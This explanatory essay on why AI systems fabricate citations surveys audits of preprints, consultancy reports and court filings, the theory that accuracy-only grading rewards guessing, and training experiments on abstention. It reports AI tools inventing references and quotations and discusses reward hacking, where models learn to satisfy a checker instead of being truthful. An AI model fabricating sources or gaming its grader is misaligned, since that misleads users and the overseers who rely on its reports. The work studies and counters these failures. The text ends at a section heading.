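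Screening removes only a minority of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations pass arXiv's moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing.

### Did research agents cause the rise?

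In both audits, the sharpest increase came in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may be responsible, because the increase came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. This is speculation, because OpenAI did not release its deep research agent until February 2025, and more authors using ordinary chatbots would produce the same increase. Topaz and colleagues attribute the timing to publication delays, which fits journals better than preprints.

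The published rate is also the product of three quantities that neither audit measures separately: the share of references that authors take from AI, the share of those that are invented, and the share of invented references that nobody catches. If AI supplies 5% of references and invents 10% of those, and authors miss half of the invented ones, the published rate is 0.25%, close to the estimate for PubMed Central. The rate would be the same if AI supplied 50% of references and invented 1% of those. The published rate can therefore rise even as models improve, if authors take more of their references from AI.

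Knowing which tool produced a false reference would help, because tools invent references at very different rates. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they gave. The citation audits found that deep research agents invented a far smaller share of their links. A few authors relying on a chatbot's memory could therefore add as many false references as a much larger number of authors using agents.

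### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

More is known about the tool used in the consultancy Deloitte's report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. CFO Dive puts the original contract at about A$440,000. The final report is dated 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it in August.

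Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book Rudge had never heard of. The book did not exist. The original statement of assurance, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, cites what appears to be the same title as an example of the academic literature that Deloitte had reviewed. Rudge found up to 20 errors, according to Newsday, and alerted the media. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, lists references to other nonexistent research and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. (The $290,000 is in US dollars.)

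Deloitte's revised report, which DEWR released in October, disclosed the use of AI. According to Accounting Times, the report described the tool as a "tool chain" based on GPT-4o that DEWR had licensed and hosted on its own cloud account. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes the revised report's statement that Deloitte had used the tool for "traceability and documentation gaps." In a letter to the firm, DEWR noted that Deloitte had confirmed using tools to complete and format citations, and that these "likely contributed" to the errors.

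GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and Deloitte's disclosure does not mention web search. If asked to complete a partial citation without search, GPT-4o would have had to fill the gaps from memory and could easily have invented a book by a real professor. The Deloitte case is often cited in discussions of AI research tools, but the disclosure fits a chatbot tidying up footnotes at least as well as an agent doing research.

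Checks at both Deloitte and DEWR clearly failed. Deloitte (2025) apologized in October and admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes." DEWR did not catch the errors before publication. Deloitte repaid its final installment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte and DEWR maintained that the report's substance and recommendations stood. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the page for the final report, records further corrections in February 2026.

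### KPMG and EY

The findings about two other large firms come from GPTZero, which sells AI detection and the citation checker it used in its investigations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined an October 2025 KPMG report about companies using AI agents. Only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Of the rest, 28 pointed to real sources but had false details, usually the title, and 12 were too vague to trace. A citation for a Japanese railway's use of AI agents led to a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

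GPTZero admits that its checker has a relatively high false positive rate, and it benefits from alarming results because it sells checkers. But the Financial Times independently verified the errors in the KPMG report, and KPMG withdrew the report from several websites, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. Raconteur reports that GPTZero also found that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report on loyalty-program fraud were to nonexistent sources. EY removed that report as well.

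GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool, and the sources lend this some support. Most of them were real, and one appears to date from July 2025, three months before publication. A model without search would probably not have produced it. But a person could have found the pages and had a chatbot format the list. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

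### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, maintains a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin normally includes a decision only if it finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Most entries involve invented cases, but some involve only false quotations or misrepresentations of real ones, so the number of filings with invented authorities is somewhat lower than 2,334.

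The true total is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every one they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. It may be too early to call this a decline, because many decisions enter the database late. The database had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from 2025 or earlier, a third more than the database had then. If the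 third-quarter count grows by a similar proportion, the decline will disappear.

Most entries contain little information about the AI tool. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026. The tool was listed as "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in 145. Only 117 listed a specific tool, most often ChatGPT, which can answer with or without searching.

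Some of the named tools do search for sources. One lawyer in a British case had used Google's AI Overview, and three of the US entries name Perplexity. In *United States v. Farris*, counsel admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the legal research service Westlaw. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Retrieval doesn't guarantee accuracy, but these cases can't show whether it makes false citations more or less common. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, and few of them are likely to pay for a specialist legal tool. ChatGPT would therefore lead the list even if it were as accurate as the alternatives.

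Some false references appeared even when the user had already found sources. A lawyer in Kentucky researched the relevant cases, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight favorable arguments. The court identified three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones in the filing.

A court filing can also contain false quotations even after someone has caught some in a draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a brief. A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

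## The theory that grading by right answers rewards guessing

In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, set out a theory that models guess because guessing scores well. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature the following April. They argue that pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to write plausible errors, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards it for keeping that tendency.

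### Why pretraining produces errors

The theory's first claim is that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Every plausible statement on a subject is either valid or an error. The argument uses a test in which half the items are valid statements, sampled in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A pretrained model can take this test without further training by classifying a statement as valid if its assigned probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise.

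Every sorting mistake now implies errors in what the model writes. If the model accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above the cutoff, and it will write the error about that often. Rejecting valid statements has a less direct effect. A calibrated model gives the low-probability statements, as a group, about the right total probability. The valid ones can account for only a little of that total, because each is below the cutoff, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases together gives the bound:

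error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the probability that the training text gives them. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so errors in real text should raise the model's error rate further. The bound is informative only if there are far more invalid statements than valid ones and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a model may do little better than chance at telling valid statements from invalid ones, which puts the bound near 100%.

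A second theorem sets a floor based on facts seen only once. It assumes that each question has one right answer, that this answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. Then, with probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

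In this formula, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The share of facts seen once in training is an estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared there, based on a method of Alan Turing's. The facts seen once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" responses, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

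The usual example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% minimum is an approximation for very large datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18% with 100 million training examples and only 8% with one million.

This theorem doesn't explain invented references well. Authors publicize their work, so most titles appear many times, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest instead that models invent references because neural networks are worse than databases at storing lists of titles.

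Both results apply to pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable after pretraining. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer with them, and it would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every input. The same example answers this claim, because a model that declines to answer also fails to agree with the standard but doesn't state a falsehood.

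### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. But suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the model is picking someone's birthday at random.

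Suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is then p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The preprint misprints the 3 as 2.) Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

Suppose an agent has ten questions and, without search, a 0.2 chance of answering each one correctly. Searching raises that chance to 0.9 on nine of them but finds nothing useful on the tenth, where the chance stays at 0.2. The table compares the expected numbers of answers under two policies.

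| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Abstain on the tenth | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 8.1 | 5.4 |

Search has cut the number of questions the agent can't answer from ten to one. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing on that question instead of admitting ignorance still adds an expected 0.2 points, the same as without search. With a three-point penalty for a wrong answer, the guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the agent does better to abstain.

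The example also shows that a better scoring rule does not prevent every error. The penalty removes 0.8 of the 1.7 expected errors, a little under half. The other 0.9 come from questions that the agent was right to answer, because it had a 90% chance of success.

### Rubrics that reward coverage

Most of this theory concerns single answers. For long responses, Kalai and colleagues count any response containing a falsehood as an error, though they say it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. Their closest example of grading long responses is WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that language models grade on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 points to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so a grader could reasonably score "I don't know" below a response that contains hallucinations.

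The arithmetic extends to research reports if a rubric scores each claim separately, which is a simplification. Suppose one item gives a point for stating the year the Orrinmouth barrier opened and 0 for leaving it out. The grader catches a share q of false claims and deducts L points for each one. A false claim that it misses earns the point, as a true one would. Including a year that has probability p of being right has an expected score of 1 − (1−p) × q × (1+L), so including the year scores better on average than leaving it out when p is above 1 − 1/(q(1+L)).

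| False claims the grader catches | Penalty | Including the claim pays if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 3 | 50% |
| 25% | 3 | 0% |

An agent has no reason to omit a doubtful claim if the grader catches every falsehood but deducts nothing, or if the penalty is large but the grader misses three-quarters of the falsehoods. If this simple model is roughly right, fact-checking and penalties discourage doubtful claims only when used together.

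Real grading is more complicated. One obvious falsehood may lower the whole report's score, which would make the agent more cautious than the table implies. A rubric might also give credit for writing that the sources disagree about the year. Reinforcement learning only pushes a model toward the highest-scoring behavior, so a reward of a few hundredths of a point may have no visible effect.

### Do benchmarks shape training?

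Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know." WildBench, the tenth, gives at most partial credit. The review shows how the field scores models, but developers may train them with quite different rewards. In the Nature paper, they reply that developers in effect optimize these scores whenever they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they offer no records of such decisions.

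They did test whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right: before / after | Wrong: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 61% | 28% / 9% |
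| GPT-5 | 49% / 42% | 44% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 36% | 47% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 34% | 30% / 20% |

The remedy cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds but lowered its accuracy by seven points, and a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only the loss. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric," in which each question states how errors and abstentions will be scored. Under this rubric, the remedy improved every model's score at every error penalty they tried. When errors carried no penalty, they adapted the remedy to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

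Benchmarks do put pressure on developers to maximize accuracy, but a company that cares about hallucination can evidently accept a lower score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, which almost never abstained.

Comparing models before and after post-training is a more direct approach. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did this with 900 questions about case law, scientific papers and medicine, using twelve versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones. Part of this was specific to citations. Compared with asking for an answer of similar length, asking for sources had an additional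 effect of 28.4 points, or 12.6 points in the preregistered analysis.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. A grader who counts references without opening them would presumably prefer it too.

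These results fit the idea that training rewards fabrication, but instruction-following could also explain them, since models trained to follow instructions will produce citations when asked. Naboulsi therefore describes reward hacking (scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself) as possible but not proven. The study's main registered prediction, that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, also failed. A comparison of obscure but real sources with questions that have no correct source showed no such pattern. This is only weak evidence against Kalai and colleagues, since a model has the same incentive to guess whether it can't recall an obscure source or no correct source exists.

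### Can models tell when they are guessing?

A penalty for errors helps only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot do this. On their account, a transformer continues patterns in text, so a low probability for a word shows that the word is unusual in that context, not that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. They conclude that changing the incentives can reduce hallucination only superficially. They propose a "Licensing Oracle," an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

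Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that a model can learn to write "I don't know" as one more pattern of text. In practice, it has to do so on the right questions, and the Nature paper's results suggest that GPT-5-mini often does. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, the model's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got only 9% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to answer, so it had tended to abstain where it was less likely to be right. The oracle, by contrast, needs a database that already contains the truth, which someone who orders a research report usually doesn't have.

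Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make a more moderate objection. They distinguish calibration (answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time) from discrimination (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones). A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so a penalty for wrong answers would make it answer every question or none.

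The standard measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Yona and colleagues found that published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a value of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

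This doesn't refute the theory about incentives, because a model with imperfect discrimination still guesses too often if wrong answers aren't penalized. But it does mean that models with better incentives would withhold a good deal of useful information. The Nature experiments also show that the models were far from using their knowledge well. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty in the question, GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

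Search might improve discrimination, since a page that states the answer, or a list of irrelevant results, is evidence that a model working from memory doesn't have. But agents need to use that evidence, and Yona and colleagues argue that a search agent also needs to know its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust a page that contradicts its memory. Zhan and colleagues' tests with unanswerable questions suggest that deep research products were still poor at recognizing a failed search.

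### Do users want abstention?

A model that withholds half of its right answers would frustrate many users, and Yona and colleagues say that developers are often unwilling to accept that loss. The right threshold also depends on the task, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, an example from Kalai and colleagues. An open rubric lets evaluators test whether one model can adapt to different thresholds. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in ordinary requests, so a model that performs well on open rubrics would still have to infer what each user wants.

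Yona and colleagues prefer a third option, in which the model gives its best answer and expresses doubt that matches its actual uncertainty. If the model would give a different year when asked again, it should write that the barrier "may have opened in 1987." The reader still gets the year, and the answer isn't a hallucination because the model doesn't present the year as fact. This approach seems especially well suited to research reports, where a reader can follow up a doubtful lead. Kalai and colleagues also see value in hedging, but note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, in which case withholding the answer may be safer.

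### A perfect fact-checker that gives no credit for abstaining

The rater-limited explanation and the guessing explanation make the same predictions for most graders. If a grader can't recognize falsehoods, both predict that fabrication will continue, even if abstaining gets some credit, because a convincing invention gets full marks. If a grader recognizes every falsehood and penalizes it heavily, both predict that fabrication will fall sharply.

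The two explanations predict different results for a grader that detects every false claim but scores it the same as "I don't know." Under the rater-limited explanation, fabrication should largely disappear, because false claims would no longer be graded as true. Under the guessing explanation, the agent should still guess when a search fails, because a guess is sometimes right and an abstention never earns credit.

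The size of the effect should depend on the type of claim. A guess at the year a barrier opened might be right one time in ten, but an invented web address is almost never right, so with perfect checking it would receive almost no reward. Even if the guessing explanation is correct, there is little reason to expect agents trained this way to keep inventing addresses, though they should keep guessing plausible dates, names and figures. A large drop in fake references alone would therefore not settle which explanation is correct. Researchers would also have to measure whether the agent still guesses on questions where it has a modest chance of being right.

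Training on questions with known answers already comes close to this condition, because the grader can detect any wrong final answer. OpenAI trained its deep research agent partly on such questions. The lack of abstentions in o3's SimpleQA results with search is consistent with the guessing explanation, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model that earned credit for abstaining.

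Neither explanation covers mistakes an agent makes confidently when combining sources. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't make the agent abstain, because its confidence is above the threshold for answering. A perfect fact-checker would mark the claim wrong, but whether the agent could learn from this to read more carefully depends on its ability as well as its incentives.

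## Training experiments that change the reward

Training on math problems with an answer key can help separate the rater-limited explanation from the guessing explanation, because the grader catches every wrong answer but gives no credit for "I don't know." Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small open-weight models this way in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), and the trained models hardly ever declined to answer questions that have no answer.

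### Unsolvable math problems

The training set had 40,007 problems, mostly from math competitions, and each ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues also ran a second version of the training with 10% unsolvable problems, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made by editing solvable ones, for example by deleting a necessary figure or making it vague.

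In one edited problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is impossible without knowing where the sequence starts. A model given the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with the second version found that many sequences would fit and replied "I don't know."

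The reward has only two values:

| Response | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

Standard training has no unsolvable problems, so "I don't know" never earns a reward. The results below list standard training first and training with 10% unsolvable problems second. The last column shows average accuracy over five math tests.

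| Model | Declined unsolvable math | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 73% | 1% / 94% | 53% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% / 90% | 9% / 99% | 53% / 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 75% | 1% / 70% | 34% / 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 1% | 16% / 35% | 49% / 47% |

The standard training made all four models decline to answer less often, cutting some refusal rates by more than 80%. The guessing explanation can account for this drop, because the models were sometimes rewarded for attempting an answer but never for saying "I don't know". The grader never rewarded a wrong answer, so the rater-limited explanation can't account for it.

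Alternatively, the models may have learned to assume that problems have solutions because every problem in the standard training had one. The second version changed both the questions and the scoring, so it can't separate their effects. Keeping the unsolvable problems but giving no credit for declining wouldn't separate them either, because every response to those problems would score zero and the training would have nothing to reinforce.

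The new reward could also teach a model to decline hard problems that do have solutions. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a problem is unsolvable, and a 5% chance that it would get the answer right if the problem is solvable. Declining has an expected score of 0.1 and answering has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so declining scores higher on average even though the problem probably has a solution. Declining such problems lowers accuracy only slightly, because the model would nearly always have been wrong, but it may explain part of the two- or three-point loss in the table. Some of the loss may also come from bad training data. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's edited problems and found that about 13% were faulty.

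The results on factual questions are striking because all the training was on math. But they don't show whether the models could tell which factual questions they could answer. The factual test has only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every one would score 100%. The five tests with answerable questions are all math.

The smallest model hardly changed on math. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces. If the smallest model almost never wrote "I don't know" during training, it rarely received the credit for doing so. It may also have been unable to recognize that information was missing.

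### Does training to reason cause hallucination?

Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the reasoning itself contributed to the problem. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with versions that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. It grouped the reasoning models by how developers had trained them. Some learned from written examples of long reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. Others had only one of these stages. For the models trained only on examples, the examples mostly came from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's output is called distillation.

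| Training | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full procedure tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. However, they measured only accuracy, which can fall because a model declines to answer more often, even if it doesn't hallucinate more. Accuracy and hallucination can also rise together, as when o3 gave more right answers than o1 on PersonQA and about twice as many wrong ones.

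The models also come from different companies and differ in many ways besides the order of training. The Qwen3-32B comparison is between the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so it doesn't measure the effect of training.

MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's 30-point drop on TriviaQA seems too large to be a loss of knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that models with only one stage of training tended to repeat the same flawed line of thought. Those trained only with reinforcement learning also gave final answers that didn't match their reasoning. It was also harder to predict from the single-stage models' internal activations whether an answer was right. If a model loses track of its uncertainty like this, a penalty for wrong answers will be less effective.

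In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on invented tool use. They wrote requests based on 296 tools, and a model could fulfill each request only with a particular tool, such as a clock for finding the current time in a given town. They tested each model with no tools and with only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, the right response was to admit that the necessary tool was missing.

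They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks with the same data and reward. One had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly.

| Version | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
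| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The two trained versions ended up with different hallucination rates, which suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine how often a model hallucinates. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the version with reasoning also learned the task much better, so part of the gap may come from how far training moved each version from the original model. If the hallucination rate rose in proportion to the training score, the version without reasoning would have reached about 60% with no tool and 89% with an irrelevant tool by the time it scored 0.45. That would explain most of the increase in the irrelevant-tool test but less than half of it in the no-tool test. Comparing the two versions at equal training scores would be a better test.

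The figures for the irrelevant tool count a response as a hallucination if the model tried to use the calculator for the weather question, even if it never stated a false temperature. The 100% therefore combines poor tool choices with invented results.

Training on grade-school math without tools also increased tool hallucination. After the tool training with reasoning, scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points. The score on an independent tool-use test rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who ran only these three tests would have thought the model had improved and missed the increase in hallucination.

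Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the study with a reasoning mode, hallucinated in 5.4% of the no-tool cases with reasoning on and 4.1% with it off, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any reasoning training. The difference between Qwen3-8B's two rates is about four requests out of 296. A model can therefore learn to reason and still avoid inventing tools most of the time. But when Qwen3-8B had an irrelevant tool, turning reasoning on raised its hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

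Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that longer reasoning is not the main cause. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall but were better at declining when asked only whether something existed. Letting them reason longer didn't increase the rate, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B did better at its medium setting than at its low one. But at medium and high settings it often ran out of space before finishing, so this comparison is less reliable.

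*HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a fully specified artificial world. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum reasoning setting. Most of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of questions. Yao and colleagues used questions that have answers, and the fully trained models got more of them right. *PhantomBench* uses questions for which any substantive answer is made up, and reasoning models did worse. A model that had learned to try harder to answer every question would produce both results. Tests that vary the amount of reasoning can't detect this effect of training, because the model has had the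 same training at every setting. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers still debate whether fully trained models hallucinate more.

### Giving credit for abstention

An experiment that isolated the effect of scoring would keep the questions the same and change only the score for each kind of response. *TruthRL* (2025) comes closer to this than the math experiment does. It first tested ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. Accuracy rose slightly, and hallucination rose much more.

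They then trained for a measure they call truthfulness, which by default scores a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. With these weights, the guessing formula implies that a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In their main example, the hallucination rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and truthfulness rose from 5.3% to 37.2%.

Truthfulness is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the other two rates can be calculated if both pairs of figures come from the same test.

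| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| After | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Wrong answers fell by 24 points, while abstentions rose by 16 and right answers by 8. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from abstaining more often. The model also abstained selectively, as only about a quarter of its attempted answers were wrong after training, compared with nearly half before.

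The model may have given more right answers because it became better at reading the documents supplied with a question, or at recalling facts it had already learned, rather than because it knew more. The result is still good evidence that the scoring rule matters, because hallucination went up under ordinary training even though the grader could recognize wrong answers there too.

### Checking answers against retrieved evidence

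*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from Meta, explains why it is difficult to train models to write research reports, which have no answer key. A program can check a math answer quickly and accurately, but a long factual answer contains many claims, and a language model judging them may itself hallucinate. Existing methods that look up each claim are more accurate but too slow for the huge number of responses that training produces. The Meta team built a faster version of one such method, VeriScore, and used it inside the training loop.

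*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a simpler reward. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a response to a prompt.
2. A program retrieves documents relevant to the response.
3. A checker compares the two and gives a score of 1 if the evidence supports everything in the response, or 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm makes responses that scored 1 more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

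An honest "I don't know" contains no false information, so it also scores 1. Without the penalty in the fourth step, a model could get the maximum score by declining every question.

In theory, the best policy under such a reward and penalty has a simple form. It multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Take the question of when the Orrinmouth barrier opened, with β = 1/3:

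| Response | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 (correct) | 30% | 1 | 57% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 1 | 38% |
| Any other year | 50% | 0 | 5% |

The model is right almost twice as often without having learned anything about the barrier. It was already more likely to give the correct year than to decline, and training kept the 3:2 ratio of correct answers to "I don't know" while removing most of the wrong answers. On a question where the original model rarely gave the right year, most of the probability would shift to "I don't know". Higher accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that a model knows more. Real training only approximates this result, and a model also has to apply what it learned to questions it hasn't seen.

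For a long answer, the binary score strongly encourages writing less. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims earns the point 60% of the time and one with 40 claims earns it only 13% of the time. Rewarding the share of supported claims instead barely discourages a single invented claim. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being false to 40 true ones lowers the expected share from 100% to 98.8%, but lowers the expected binary score from 1 to 0.5. *Train for Truth* favors the binary version because it gives a cleaner signal.

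Either version can teach a model to write what the checker accepts instead of what is true. If the checker misses one false claim in five, a response with one falsehood still earns the point 20% of the time, and training will favor the kinds of falsehood the checker tends to miss. A strict checker can make the opposite error and reject obscure truths. The correct opening year for the barrier, for example, scores zero if no retrieved page gives it.

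To find out why errors fell, researchers would have to count true claims per response as well as false ones, and test with a different checker from the one used in training. If a model trained with VeriScore improves only when it is also tested with VeriScore, it has probably learned what VeriScore rewards.

### Rewarding each step

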